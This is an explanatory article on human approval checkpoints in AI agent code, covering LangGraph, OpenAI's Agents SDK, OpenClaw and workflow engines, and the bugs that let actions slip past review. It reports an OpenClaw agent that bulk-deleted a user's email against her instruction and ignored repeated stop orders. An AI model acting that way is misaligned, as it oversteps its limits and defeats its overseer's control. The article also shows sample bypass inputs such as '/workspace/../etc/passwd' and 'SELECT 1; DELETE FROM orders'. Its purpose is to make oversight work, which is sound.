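# Human approval checkpoints in AI agent code: design patterns and failure modes

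## What a human checkpoint in agent code is

A human approval checkpoint is a point in a program's code where the program stops and waits for a person to approve, change or refuse what it is about to do. Developers add checkpoints to AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose actions and ordinary software to carry them out. An agent connected to a company's systems can send money or delete files within seconds, and a checkpoint gives someone the chance to object first. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent systems in production use as of April 2026 and found that 15 ask the user to approve individual operations while the agent works.

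A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it needs tools, which are functions a developer has made available to it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) gives reading an email, transferring funds and deleting a file as examples. The model writes a request, known as a tool call, that contains the name of a function and its arguments. The surrounding software runs the function and returns the result to the model, which may then make another call. A run is the whole sequence, from the task the user sets to the last result. The checkpoint comes after the model makes a tool call and before the software runs the function.

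### A refund that waits for a supervisor

Suppose a shop has an agent answer its customers. One customer writes that an order arrived broken, and the model asks for `issue_refund` with $480 on that order. The shop does not want refunds of that size to go out unseen. The refund is therefore a protected action, one that must not run without an approval, and the shop makes a supervisor the reviewer, the person who answers. In pseudocode:

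```
def handle(call):                  # issue_refund(order="7731", amount=480)
    if call.name == "issue_refund" and call.amount > 100:
        answer = ask_person(
            to      = "refund supervisors",
            show    = [call, customer_message, order_record],
            options = ["approve", "change", "refuse"],
            wait    = "24 hours", if_no_answer = "refuse")
        if answer.choice == "refuse":
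            return "The supervisor refused. No money was sent."
        call = answer.call         # the call as approved or changed
    return run_tool(call)
```

Only the last line issues the refund. For a $30 refund, the condition on the second line is false and the program goes straight to the last line. For $480, it stops at `ask_person`, which sends the supervisor an approval request, meaning the material she sees and the question she has to decide. If she refuses, the function returns before it reaches the last line, and the model receives a sentence saying that she refused. If she changes the amount to $240, the program runs the call with the new amount.

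The approver may answer in a minute or the next morning, so the program must store a record of where it stopped so that it can continue. Some frameworks confusingly call this record a "checkpoint", though it is different from the stop itself.

### Five choices

Anyone who writes a checkpoint decides five things: what triggers the stop, what the reviewer sees, who may answer, which answers are possible, and what happens if nobody answers. Developers can easily make these decisions by accident, by leaving a default unchanged. LangGraph and OpenClaw show how widely the decisions can differ. LangGraph is LangChain's framework for building agents. OpenClaw is a finished, open-source agent that people run on their own computers. Krebs on Security (2026) says it was released in November 2025 and describes it managing a user's inbox and calendar, running programs and browsing the web.

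The trigger in the refund code is a tool's name plus an amount. In LangGraph, the developer calls `interrupt()` wherever the pause should come, and ordinary program logic can decide whether the call happens, as LangChain's *Interrupts* explains. OpenClaw has a checkpoint for shell commands, the typed commands that operate a computer directly. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, the owner can set it to ask always, never, or only when a command is missing from a list of permitted ones. But a name alone is a coarse trigger. An owner who permits `python3` so that the agent can run one harmless script has also permitted `python3 -c`, which executes whatever code follows it. OpenClaw therefore offers a strict setting that asks about such inline code even when the list permits the program. The refund code checks the amount for the same reason, since `issue_refund` can issue a refund of $4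 or $4,000.

The developer also decides what the reviewer sees. LangGraph passes on any structured data that the developer gives to `interrupt()`. The first example in its documentation passes only the question "Do you approve this action?", without describing the action. A later example, for an agent that sends email, passes the recipient, the subject line and the full text. Both examples pause the agent, but only the email example gives the reviewer anything to judge.

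Developers can easily overlook who may answer an approval request. LangGraph's documented arguments for `interrupt()` specify what to show and, optionally, the form of the answer, but not who the reviewer is, so the application must check that a supervisor gave the approval. OpenClaw broadcasts each request to its operators' connected apps. According to its documentation, approvals reduce accidental execution but do not separate one user's authority from another's. That may suit a personal assistant with one owner, but a shop would need something stricter, or someone might be able to approve a refund from the customer's own chat window.

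A reviewer must at least be able to answer yes or no. In LangChain's email example, the reviewer can also change the recipient, subject or text before the message is sent. OpenClaw offers "allow once", "deny" and "allow always". Unlike the other two, "allow always" adds an entry to the permitted list, which approves future requests before anyone has seen them.

A checkpoint also needs a rule for what happens when no one responds. A LangGraph run waits indefinitely. If OpenClaw needs an approval but can't reach a screen to ask on, it refuses to run the command by default, but the owner can set it to run the command anyway. A code comment in lecture slides from UT Austin gives a strict rule: never convert an unavailable operator into implied permission.

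### An instruction in the prompt is not a checkpoint

A simpler way to make an agent ask first is to instruct it in the prompt, the text that the model receives along with the conversation. The shop could delete the `if` block and add this sentence to the prompt: "Get a supervisor's approval before any refund above $100." Much of the time this works, because the sentence makes the model more likely to request permission. But the software that executes tool calls does not act on that sentence, so if the model requests the refund anyway, `run_tool` pays it. With the `if` block in place, the program still stops even if the model loses the instruction, misreads it or a customer tricks it.

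Wang and colleagues say the same of the plain-language rule files that users write for coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor. The model that might go wrong also interprets the rules, which the researchers call "no better than asking the agent to promise to behave".

A case from February 2026 made the difference widely known. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, had OpenClaw go through her email and suggest what to archive or delete. Her instruction, quoted in a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, ended with "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting mail in bulk. According to Willison's description of her screenshot, she wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01 pm, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent kept issuing commands, including one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". She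 could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. By the time she killed the processes there, it had trashed or archived hundreds of messages. Her post had close to 10 million views by early March, according to Ahmed (2026) in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*.

Yue attributes the instruction's failure to compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains that the emails count towards that limit. When the space fills up, the software compresses the earlier material and loses detail. Yue had used the same routine for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real one was large enough to trigger compaction. She wrote that the agent "lost my original instruction" in the process.

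This diagnosis is plausible and probably explains most of what happened, but it is her own, and the public account rests on her posts and screenshots. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had earlier removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find from the agent's settings files, but might have missed one and had not figured that part out yet. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* reports that when she asked afterwards whether the agent remembered the rule, it answered "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." That seems to contradict the idea that the instruction was lost, but it should carry little weight because her question had just restated the rule, and a model's explanation of its earlier conduct is newly generated text, which is much weaker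 evidence than a log.

Tom's Hardware reports that commenters told Yue a plain "stop" message is hard-coded into OpenClaw. None of her three orders to stop the run, shown in the screenshot, consists of that word alone. If the commenters were right, her wording may have differed by only a word or two from a command that the software would have carried out regardless of what the model did, though nobody has shown that this is what went wrong.

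Whatever made the model drop the rule, the deletions ran without anyone's approval, so no working checkpoint blocked them. OpenClaw's security documentation, in a copy from May 2026, describes guardrails in the prompt as "soft guidance only" and assigns hard enforcement to approvals, tool restrictions and similar controls. For a single trusted owner, commands run without approval prompts by default, which the document describes as intentional. It is unknown how Yue had set up her own copy in February. Her screenshot shows the agent running shell commands, which OpenClaw's approvals cover, so a user who gave the same instruction but set approvals to ask every time would have seen a prompt before the first deletion.

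Code can also enforce a limit without involving a person. OpenClaw's *Policy as code* describes a read-only session in which the model has no tools for editing or writing files, so it has nothing to ask permission for. UT Austin's slides on agent permissions distinguish what an agent can touch from when it must ask. A refund tool that cannot pay more than $1,000, whoever approves, restricts what the agent can touch, whereas the supervisor's $480 decision is an example of when it must ask.

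### Review after the fact

The shop could instead let every refund go through and give the supervisor a list each evening. Unlike a checkpoint, this review after the fact cannot prevent a payment. The supervisor can only ask for the money back or correct the agent's rules for tomorrow. This may be the better choice for small refunds, since no customer waits and she can read the list in one sitting. For actions that nobody can undo, a late review only establishes what happened.

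Watching the agent live falls between the two. Yue was more or less doing this, and the case shows its weakness: the program carries on unless the person intervenes in time, whereas at a checkpoint it does nothing until the person answers. A sensible design can use both kinds of review. The UT Austin slides propose keeping a receipt for each action that records the predicted effects beforehand, the approver's identity at execution and the observed effects afterwards. They also allow an emergency route around normal approval, provided it has stronger identity checks and someone later reviews its use.

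### From console prompts to settings on tools

The earliest popular agents already had crude checkpoints. Auto-GPT, an open-source program from the spring of 2023, printed each proposed command in the console and waited for the user to type "y" or "n", so someone had to be at the keyboard while the program ran. In 2024 LangGraph let developers save a run's state and pause it before a chosen step, so a person could answer hours later and from another machine. It added the `interrupt()` function at the end of that year. During 2025 approval became a setting on individual tools. OpenAI's Agents SDK, a library for building agents, let developers mark a tool as needing approval, and LangChain's version 1.0 let them list which tools require review and which answers a reviewer may give. Coding agents still ask developers yes/no questions in a terminal.

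### Two ways to fail

The refund checkpoint's software can fail. The run may never resume after the supervisor answers, or it may pay an approved refund twice or pay one that she refused. Even when the software works, the supervisor may approve a refund she should have refused, perhaps because it is the fortieth request that day and she has stopped reading them. This is usually called rubber-stamping. In one group of Yan's experiment, participants supervised a simulated agent under rules they had written themselves. The agent carried out 148 actions that went beyond its assigned task, and participants had personally approved 133 of them.

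Studying the pause and studying the supervisor's judgement require different evidence. Framework documentation describes how the pause is supposed to behave, and software tests show whether it does, especially tests that crash the program or refuse a request on purpose. Neither reveals anything about the supervisor's judgement. Usage records show how often people approve requests and sometimes how quickly, but a high approval rate could mean that reviewers are careless or that the agent mostly asks for reasonable things. Surveys show what people believe about their own habits. Measuring how many bad requests get through requires knowing in advance which requests are bad, and that usually takes an experiment with planted ones, in a setting more artificial than a working day. Mathematical models of how often an agent should ask depend on all this evidence because they assume values for the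 reviewer's error rate and the burden of interrupting her.

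## How a run pauses for a person and resumes

The refund code calls `ask_person` like any other function, but the program has to keep track of where it stopped until the supervisor answers. It can stay in memory and wait. It can save its state and exit, and another process can continue later. Or it can run under a workflow engine, which logs every completed step and uses the log to return the program to where it stopped. The choice determines what the program loses if the server restarts and which lines of code run twice.

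### Waiting in memory

The simplest version is a blocking call. In Python it takes one line:

```
answer = input("Refund $480 on order 7731? [y/N] ")
if answer == "y":
    issue_refund(order="7731", amount=480)
```

When a program asks for approval through a console prompt, it halts at that line with all its variables in memory, then continues from the next line once someone types an answer. Resuming doesn't rerun any code, and the developer doesn't need a database to store the paused run. Auto-GPT's console prompts worked this way, and it's still a reasonable design for a coding agent whose user is at the terminal.

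`input()` suits the shop badly. ZenML's *Human in the loop* points out that it blocks one Python process, whereas a wait that relies on durable storage can outlast the process that started it. If the shop uses `input()` and installs a new version of its software at midnight, the restart ends the run, and the supervisor's answer in the morning can't resume it.

In AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for teams of agents, `UserProxyAgent` represents the human. Calling it blocks the whole team until the person answers. Microsoft warns that during this wait the team is in an "unstable state that cannot be saved or resumed".

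Blocking is also a problem across a network, because a server may have to hold a connection open until the person responds. The Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting agents to tools, addressed this in its 28 July 2026 version. *Non-blocking human-in-the-loop agents* (Caldeira, 2026) describes how the protocol's new "Multi Round-Trip Requests" let an agent pause for approval without a long-lived connection.

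### Saving the state and exiting

Oracle's *Interrupts & human-in-the-loop* describes both a blocking call and an alternative for long waits, in which the agent saves its state and exits. When someone later clicks in a browser, in Slack or on an email link, a separate process loads the state and continues with the answer. LangGraph's `interrupt()` works this way.

In LangGraph the developer splits an agent into nodes, which are ordinary functions that each perform a step, and joins them into a graph that determines which node runs next. The nodes share a set of named values, the state, and each node's return value updates it. Here the refund is a single node:

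```
def refund_node(state):
    answer = interrupt({
        "question": "Approve this refund?",
        "order": state["order"],
        "amount": state["amount"]})
    if answer["approved"]:
        issue_refund(state["order"], state["amount"])
        return {"status": "refunded"}
    return {"status": "refused"}

# builder holds the graph that contains refund_node
graph  = builder.compile(checkpointer=database_store)
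config = {"configurable": {"thread_id": "refund-7731"}}

# Monday evening
result = graph.invoke({"order": "7731", "amount": 480}, config)
notify_supervisor(result["__interrupt__"])

# Tuesday morning, in another process
graph.invoke(Command(resume={"approved": True}), config)
```

`checkpointer` is LangGraph's name for the store of saved state, and `thread_id` is the label under which the store files this run.

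On Monday evening, `invoke` starts the graph, and `refund_node` runs until it calls `interrupt()`, which raises a Python exception that stops the node partway through. LangGraph catches the exception, writes the state to the store and returns to the code that called `invoke`. The returned result contains the payload, which is the dictionary the node passed to `interrupt()`, under the key `__interrupt__`. The payload has to be plain data such as text, numbers and lists, since a store can't save a function or an open database connection. LangGraph only returns the payload to the caller, so the shop's own code must turn it into an email or a web page. The process can now exit.

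On Tuesday the supervisor clicks "approve", and the shop's web server calls `invoke` again with the same thread identifier and her answer wrapped in `Command(resume=...)`. LangGraph finds the saved state and runs the node. This time `interrupt()` returns `{"approved": True}` instead of raising an exception. The node assigns that value to `answer`, and the refund goes out.

LangGraph passes on whatever answer it receives, so an answer of the wrong type can turn a refusal into an approval. Python treats any non-empty text as true. If the web form submits the text "false" instead of the value `False`, the test `if answer["approved"]` succeeds and the shop pays. Since version 1.2.12, developers can give `interrupt()` a `response_schema` that describes the answer they expect. If the schema is a Python type, LangGraph converts the answer to fit or rejects it. If the schema is a plain JSON Schema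 dictionary, LangGraph shows it to the caller but doesn't check the answer against it, according to LangChain.

OpenAI's Agents SDK also saves state, but it pauses before the tool's function starts, because it checks the tool's `needs_approval` setting when the model requests the tool. According to OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, the run then returns with a list called `interruptions`, which contains the name and arguments of each tool call that needs a decision. The application converts the result into a `RunState` object and then into text, which it can store in a database or a file. Later it rebuilds the object from the text, calls `approve` or `reject` on each pending item, and passes the object back to the runner. If it decides on only some of the items, those calls can go ahead and the run pauses again for the rest.

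LangGraph manages its own store for paused runs, whereas OpenAI's SDK gives the application text to store itself. That text includes the application's context, meaning any data the developer attached to the run, so a database password in the context is saved wherever the application stores its pending approvals. OpenAI advises keeping secrets out of the context.

The position of the pause matters more. OpenAI's SDK doesn't pause a run partway through a tool function, so if the `issue_refund` tool contained a line that emails the customer, that line would run once, after the approval. A LangGraph node can pause partway through, so the lines above the pause must be either rerun or skipped when the run resumes.

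### Rebuilding the run from a log

Workflow engines have their own answer to the half-finished function, and the technique is older than today's agents. Microsoft's *Human interaction pattern* gives an approval workflow for the durable-task software in its Azure cloud. The developer writes an orchestrator, a function that sets the order of the steps, and puts all contact with the outside world into separate functions called activities. Applied to the refund, the workflow would run like this:

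1. The orchestrator calls an activity that emails the supervisor.
2. It starts a timer for the deadline and, at the same time, waits for an outside event, which Microsoft's code names `approval_response`.
3. If the event arrives first, the orchestrator cancels the timer and calls an activity that acts on her answer. If the timer runs out first, it records a timeout.

During step 2, no process has to wait. The engine has already logged the completed steps, so it can remove the orchestrator from memory. When the supervisor answers, the engine runs the orchestrator again from its first line, as Microsoft's *Durable orchestrations* explains. During this rerun, which engineers call replay, the code reaches the call that emails the supervisor, and the engine returns the logged result instead of sending the email again. By the time the code reaches the wait, its variables have their old values back.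 The supervisor's answer is now there, so the orchestrator goes on to the payment.

Temporal, another engine, also uses replay to recover from crashes. Temporal's *Event History walkthrough with the Python SDK* follows a pizza order whose process dies partway through. A process then fetches the log and runs the code from the start with the original order, but takes the results of finished activities from the log, so the customer gets only one bill.

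Replay works only if the orchestrator makes the same requests in the same order each time. In Temporal's counterexample, a workflow waits four hours before requesting a daily report if a random number is 50 or higher. On the first run the number is 84, so the log shows a timer. On replay it is 14, so the code skips the timer and requests the report. That request doesn't match the log, so the replay can't continue. Developers therefore put database queries, network requests and calls to a language model into activities, whose results the engine records. Temporal supplies replay-safe versions of clocks and random numbers. The rule about model calls matters most for the shop, because if the orchestrator called the model directly, a replay would call it again, and the second answer might be a refund of $520.

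AWS Step Functions, Amazon's engine, defines a workflow as a list of states in a JSON file, so it needs to store which state it has reached and the accompanying data, and doesn't replay code. For an approval, it generates a task token, a long random string, and sends it out with the request. In AWS's *Deploying a workflow that waits for human approval in Step Functions*, the workflow emails the request to a person. The workflow waits up to a year for someone to return the token by calling `SendTaskSuccess` or `SendTaskFailure`, according to AWS's *Discover service integration patterns in Step Functions*.

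The token also keeps late and repeated answers from taking effect. If the step times out, the engine generates a new token. If a supervisor then clicks the link in the old email, AWS returns an error, as it does for any token that has expired or whose task has already closed. A second click on "approve" produces the same error.

### LangGraph runs the node again

When a LangGraph run resumes, the node that paused starts again from its first line. According to LangChain's current documentation, the runtime "does not resume from the exact line" where the code called `interrupt()`. This resembles replay, but the store keeps no record of ordinary calls made inside a half-finished node. If the node sent an email before pausing, it can therefore send the same email again when the run resumes.

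Suppose the shop wants to reassure the customer while the supervisor decides, and the developer puts the email at the top of the node:

```
def refund_node(state):
    send_email(state["customer"], "We are reviewing your refund.")
    answer = interrupt({"question": "Approve this refund?",
                        "amount": state["amount"]})
    if answer["approved"]:
        issue_refund(state["order"], state["amount"])
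```

The customer gets the email on Monday evening, when the node first runs, and again on Tuesday morning, when the supervisor answers. This happens even if she refuses. If the shop adds a second `interrupt()` below the first, so that the finance department must approve too, the customer gets three:

| Call | What the node does | Emails so far | Refunds so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| First `invoke` | Sends the email, stops for the supervisor | 1 | 0 |
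| Resume with the supervisor's approval | Sends the email, receives her answer, stops for finance | 2 | 0 |
| Resume with finance's approval | Sends the email, receives both answers, pays | 3 | 1 |

In general, a line above *n* pauses in the same node runs *n* + 1 times. In this example, the refund goes out once only because its line comes after the last pause. If the code issued the refund after the supervisor's approval and then paused again in the same node to ask whether to add a voucher, the shop would refund the customer twice.

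A model call that comes before the pause in a node also runs again when the node resumes. If a node calls the model to set a refund amount and then pauses for a supervisor to approve it, the second call may leave the variable holding a different amount from the $480 the supervisor saw.

According to LangChain's documentation, a resumed node re-runs from the top. *Human-in-the-Loop Patterns*, a chapter of Leanpub's *LangChain and LlamaIndex Projects Lab Book*, says instead that "Resume is not restart" and that the node "does not re-run from the top", although the book covers LangGraph 1.0 and was written with 2026 in mind. The chapter's first example could not have exposed the mistake, because its node has no code above `interrupt()` and so prints the same output whether it re-runs from the top or continues from the call. LangChain's step-by-step summary may have contributed to the mistake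 by describing the graph as suspended "at the exact point" of the call. The graph does stop there, but it resumes from the top of the node.

The misunderstanding could do damage in the chapter's next example, where one node loops over all the tool calls in the model's message. The node pauses for approval if a call is on a list of dangerous tools, and runs each call before moving on to the next. If the message contains two email calls, the node sends the first email once the reviewer approves it, then pauses for the second. When the reviewer approves the second, the node restarts, receives the earlier approval again and sends the first email again. The chapter tests only one email per message, so the duplicate never appears. A LangChain example has a similar loop, with the pause inside the email tool, and by LangChain's own rule it would also send the first email twice.

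Loops that repeat a question until the answer is valid are worse. A developer might use one to let the supervisor enter a different amount, repeating the prompt whenever she types something that isn't a number. The first resume repeats one round of the loop, the second repeats two, and so on, so the total grows with the square of the number of answers. One version of LangChain's page overstates this growth as exponential. LangChain recommends pausing once per node and having the graph return to the node if the answer is invalid.

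### Sending the email once

The quickest fix is to move the pause to the top of the node. Everything below it then runs once, provided the node contains no other pause and doesn't fail partway. But the customer then doesn't get the email until the supervisor answers, which defeats the purpose of this email. The fix suits actions that should wait for approval anyway.

Giving the pause a node of its own keeps the original order:

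```
def email_node(state):
    send_email(state["customer"], "We are reviewing your refund.")
    return {"status": "under review"}

def approval_node(state):
    answer = interrupt({"question": "Approve this refund?",
                        "amount": state["amount"]})
    return {"approved": answer["approved"]}

def payment_node(state):
    if state["approved"]:
        issue_refund(state["order"], state["amount"],
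                     idempotency_key=state["refund_id"])
        return {"status": "refunded"}
    return {"status": "refused"}
```

By the time the run pauses, `email_node` has finished and LangGraph has saved its result. On Tuesday the run restarts at `approval_node`, where nothing can do harm by running twice. Putting a model call in an earlier node also keeps it from running again, so the amount the supervisor saw now comes from the saved state.

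The separation fails if the developer wraps these nodes in a smaller graph and calls that graph from a node of a larger one. LangChain warns that the outer node also restarts from its first line on resume. If the outer node sends an email before calling the smaller graph, the email goes out twice, even though the pause is in a different function.

`payment_node` contains the other repair, an idempotency key, which is an identifier sent with a request so that the receiving service can recognise a repeat. If the payment service has already handled a request with this key, it doesn't pay again. The email could carry a key too, if the email service accepts them.

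The key has to be the same each time the node repeats a request. If the code generates a random key inside the node, above a pause, each run produces a new key, and the service treats the repeat as a new request. The key also has to differ between separate refunds. If the key were the order number, the shop could refund one broken cup on Monday but not a second cup from the same order on Thursday. The refund code therefore reads `refund_id` from the saved state, where an earlier node put it.

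Payments need an idempotency key even when the pause has its own node. According to LangChain's documentation, a node can fail after performing an action but before finishing. If the machine crashes just after the payment service accepts the refund, the store has no record that `payment_node` completed, and a retry issues the refund again. Workflow engines have the same problem because their log prevents a second call only after it has recorded the first call's result. If an activity crashes before then, the automatic retry repeats whatever the activity had already done.

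Some companies have a separate system that handles approvals and runs the approved jobs. LangChain advises submitting the job to that system in one node, saving the job's identifier, and pausing in a later node. When the run resumes, the later node uses the identifier to look up the job. If the approval is still pending, the node pauses again and doesn't submit a second job.

### Answers that go astray

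When a node contains several pauses, LangGraph keeps the answers in a list. When the node runs again, the first `interrupt()` it reaches gets the first answer, the second gets the second, and so on. LangGraph matches answers to pauses only by position and doesn't compare the questions.

This goes wrong when the number of questions can change between runs:

```
def refund_node(state):
    if fraud_system.has_hold(state["customer"]):
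        if not interrupt("Lift the fraud hold?"):
            return {"status": "held"}
    if interrupt("Refund $480?"):
        issue_refund(state["order"], state["amount"])
```

On Monday evening there is no hold, so the supervisor sees "Refund $480?" and approves. Overnight the fraud system places a hold on the customer. On Tuesday the node restarts, finds the hold and reaches "Lift the fraud hold?" first. It applies the only answer in the list, her yes to the refund, to that question. The node then pauses at "Refund $480?" again. She assumes the repeat is a glitch and approves, so the refund goes out even though nobody knowingly lifted the fraud hold.

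An earlier node could check for a hold and save the result, so both runs of this node would see the same value. Putting the two questions in separate nodes would also work. If several branches of a graph pause at the same time, LangGraph gives each pause its own identifier, and the application can return each answer with its identifier.

An exception handler can remove the pause altogether. `interrupt()` stops the node by raising an exception, and Python programmers often wrap risky code in a handler that catches every exception and writes it to a log:

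```
try:
    check_order(state["order"])
    if not interrupt("Refund $480?"):
        return {"status": "refused"}
except Exception as error:
    log(error)
issue_refund(state["order"], state["amount"])
```

The handler catches the signal to pause along with any real errors, so LangGraph never receives it. The program logs an entry and moves on to the last line. The shop pays $480, and the supervisor never sees a request. LangChain recommends keeping `interrupt()` away from error-prone code, or catching only specific error types.

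Losing the saved state has the opposite effect and leaves an approved refund unpaid. Many of LangChain's examples use `InMemorySaver`, which keeps the saved state in the program's own memory. This is convenient for trying things out, but a comment in one example recommends something more durable in production. If the shop copies `InMemorySaver` into its software unchanged, a restart on Monday night erases every pending refund, just as it would with the blocking call. Pearson, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Based Agentic AI with LangGraph*, built a policy-review agent that pauses on high-risk questions, and they warn that without a store such a case can't complete after the pause.

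A run can also fail to resume when its state is saved in the database. If the web server resumes with a new thread identifier, LangGraph opens a new thread with an empty state, and the original refund stays paused. This can happen if a developer generates a new identifier for every web request. The approval request should include the original identifier, for example in the link that the supervisor clicks. Each run should also have its own identifier, because anything that uses the same identifier opens the same saved state.

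Tests have also found approvals that disappear on resume for other reasons, and a later section covers them.

### Code that changes during the pause

Developers may install new code while a run waits a night or a weekend for approval. The new version then has to interpret state that the old version saved.

LangGraph matches answers to questions by position, so even a small edit is risky. Suppose a developer adds the question "Has the customer returned the item?" above the refund question on Monday night. On Tuesday, the new code reaches the new question first and uses the supervisor's yes to the refund as the answer. The shop's records now show that she confirmed the return, though nobody asked her about it. LangChain's rule is to keep the pauses in the same order each time a node runs, and an update can break that rule as easily as a condition in the code can.

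Temporal catches many such changes because it compares the new code's requests with the log. If the new version calls an extra activity before the approval, the replay finds a mismatch and stops. By default, Temporal treats the mismatch as a temporary fault and keeps retrying, so the workflow stays open and the refund stays unpaid until a developer fixes the code. That is safer than paying on a misplaced answer, though the customer may wait a long time before anyone notices. Developers can find the problem before release with a replay test, which runs the current code against the logs of earlier workflows. Temporal also supports versioning, which lets running workflows keep following the old path.

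OpenAI leaves it to the application to keep saved runs compatible. A change to the model, the prompt or a tool's definition can make a saved run incompatible, so OpenAI's guide recommends storing a version marker with each run and using it to send the run to matching code. The JavaScript edition also recommends installing two versions of the SDK side by side if approvals may still be pending during an upgrade. The shop would then have to keep the old version installed until someone had approved or rejected every refund that started under it.

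## Where in the code a checkpoint is declared

In the examples so far, developers usually declared the pause close to the payment it guarded. They also declare it in a setting on the tool, in a table that covers all the tools, in a box on a diagram, or at the edge of a sandbox. The choice affects how much the supervisor sees and which refunds go through without her review. The sketches below leave out error handling and idempotency keys.

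### A pause written inside a step

LangGraph's `interrupt()` works inside a tool's own function as well as in a node:

```
@tool
def issue_refund(order: str, amount: int):
    """Send money back to a customer."""
    record = orders.get(order)
    if amount > 100:
        answer = interrupt({
            "order": order, "amount": amount,
            "customer_paid": record.total,
            "refunds_this_year": refunds.count(record.customer)})
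        if answer["choice"] != "approve":
            return "The supervisor refused. No money was sent."
        amount = answer.get("amount", amount)
    return payments.refund(order, amount)
```

When the checkpoint is inside the tool function, an `if` statement written by the developer determines whether the run stops. The function looks up the order before reaching that statement, so the supervisor can see that the customer paid $480 and has already had six refunds this year. LangChain recommends this placement when the approval logic should be kept with the tool, because the checkpoint then applies wherever the graph calls the tool.

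An `interrupt()` call inside one tool doesn't cover the shop's other tools. If a colleague adds `issue_store_credit` and forgets the call, the agent can give away credit without human review. Someone has to read every function to find out which tools pause.

Sometimes the checkpoint is declared in another company's code. Cloudflare's *Human in the loop* describes requests for human input defined by the developer of an MCP server, a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol. A team that relies on these requests depends on that developer to decide when to ask a person.

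### A breakpoint before a named step

LangGraph can also pause at a node without any change to the node's code:

```
graph = builder.compile(checkpointer=database_store,
                        interrupt_before=["payment_node"])

graph.invoke({"order": "7731", "amount": 480}, config)  # stops
graph.invoke(None, config)                              # continues
```

Every run that reaches `payment_node` stops there, whether the refund is $4 or $4,000. The breakpoint doesn't include a question for the supervisor or receive an answer, since the `None` in the last line only tells LangGraph to continue. The shop has to build the approval request from the saved state. If the supervisor refuses, the shop must leave the run paused or change the state so that the node doesn't issue the refund.

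A node's name is a poor description of what the node does. Many agents run all their tools in a single node, so a breakpoint there stops order lookups as well as refunds. If a developer later moves the payment to a new node, the breakpoint stays on the old one. There is also an `interrupt_after` setting, which would pause the run only after the payment had been made.

In August 2025, LangChain listed fixed breakpoints and `interrupt()` as two ways to pause a graph for human review. Its current guide reserves breakpoints for debugging and advises against using them for approvals.

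### A setting on the tool

OpenAI's Agents SDK attaches the rule to the tool's definition. In the JavaScript edition the rule can be `true`, or a function that examines the arguments:

```
const issueRefund = tool({
  name: "issue_refund",
  description: "Send money back to a customer",
  parameters: refundSchema,
  needsApproval: async (_context, { amount }) => amount > 100,
  execute: async ({ order, amount }) => payments.refund(order, amount),
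});
```

According to OpenAI, the rule still applies when one agent hands the customer to another or calls another agent as a tool, and the request appears in the outer run's list of pending approvals. Some of the SDK's guardrails, which are automatic checks without a person, cover only part of a chain of agents. Input guardrails run only for the first agent, and output guardrails only for the agent that produces the final answer, according to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*. If a front-desk agent passes the customer to a refunds agent, input guardrails don't check the refunds agent's input. OpenAI therefore advises developers to put validation next to the tool that causes the effect.

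Microsoft's Agent Framework has a similar setting, `approval_mode="always_require"`. *Using function tools with human in the loop approvals* shows the setting fixed for each tool, so a shop that used it alone would need a second refund tool, capped at $100, to issue small refunds without approval. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, puts the approval rule and the action in one function, which returns a result to settle a small payment at once or `null` to pause for a person's approval.

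A rule that checks each call separately misses patterns across calls. Five refunds of $96 on the same order total $480, but none triggers the pause. The rule also doesn't cover other tools that can reach the same payment service, such as one that runs shell commands.

If developers paste sample code into the shop's software unchanged, its checkpoint can approve calls without asking anyone. OpenAI's short example prints "Approval required" and approves the call on the next line. Microsoft's sample loop sets the user's answer to `True`, with a comment telling developers to replace it with real input. OpenAI's SDK also lets developers use an `onApproval` function to approve or reject the shell tool's commands in code, so a recorded approval doesn't always mean that a person answered.

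### One table for every tool

LangChain offers an approval table as middleware, meaning code that the framework runs around an agent's model and tool calls. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* documents the format:

```
def over_100(request):
    return request.tool_call["args"]["amount"] > 100

HumanInTheLoopMiddleware(interrupt_on={
    "issue_refund":  {"allowed_decisions": ["approve", "edit", "reject"],
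                      "when": over_100},
    "send_email":    {"allowed_decisions": ["approve", "reject"]},
    "look_up_order": False})
```

The developer can now read the whole policy in one place, and so can a security officer who has never seen the tools' code. But the middleware pauses only for tools that the table lists. `issue_store_credit` still gets through if nobody adds it, as does a refund tool that somebody renames. A developer can close this gap by building the table from the agent's own list of tools, with review as the default:

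```
rules = {t.name: {"allowed_decisions": ["approve", "reject"]}
         for t in tools}
rules["look_up_order"] = False
```

Strands Agents, another library for building agents, has a central handler that first checks whether a call is allowed, then checks whether it is trusted, and refers everything else to a person.

Some tables have a third outcome, deny, for calls that no reviewer should be able to approve. Wang and colleagues note that Claude Code lets users sort actions into allow, ask and deny. For agents that do authorised security testing, OpenAI recommends denying credential theft and actions against targets outside the agreed scope, and pausing for human review when an action is ambiguous or high-risk.

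Conditions in a table need the same scrutiny as other security code. One of LangChain's sample conditions skips review for any file whose path begins with `/workspace/`. This lets through `/workspace/../etc/passwd`, which is outside the workspace because the two dots mean "go up one folder". Another skips review for database queries that begin with `SELECT`, the command for reading data. `SELECT 1; DELETE FROM orders` would therefore skip review, and some database connections will run both commands. These are teaching examples, and a well-written tool would reject such input itself, but a developer could easily copy them unchanged.

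The condition also runs a second time when the agent resumes. Suppose the shop requires approval only outside office hours:

```
def after_hours(request):
    return now().hour < 9 or now().hour >= 18
```

The condition that decides whether a call needs approval should depend only on values that can't change during the pause, such as the call's arguments. LangChain evaluates the condition again after the reviewer answers, and if the result is now `False`, the middleware ignores the answer, "even a `reject`", according to its documentation. For example, suppose refunds need approval only outside office hours. If a refund pauses at 8 p.m. on Monday and the supervisor rejects it at 9:05 a.m. on Tuesday, LangChain still issues it.

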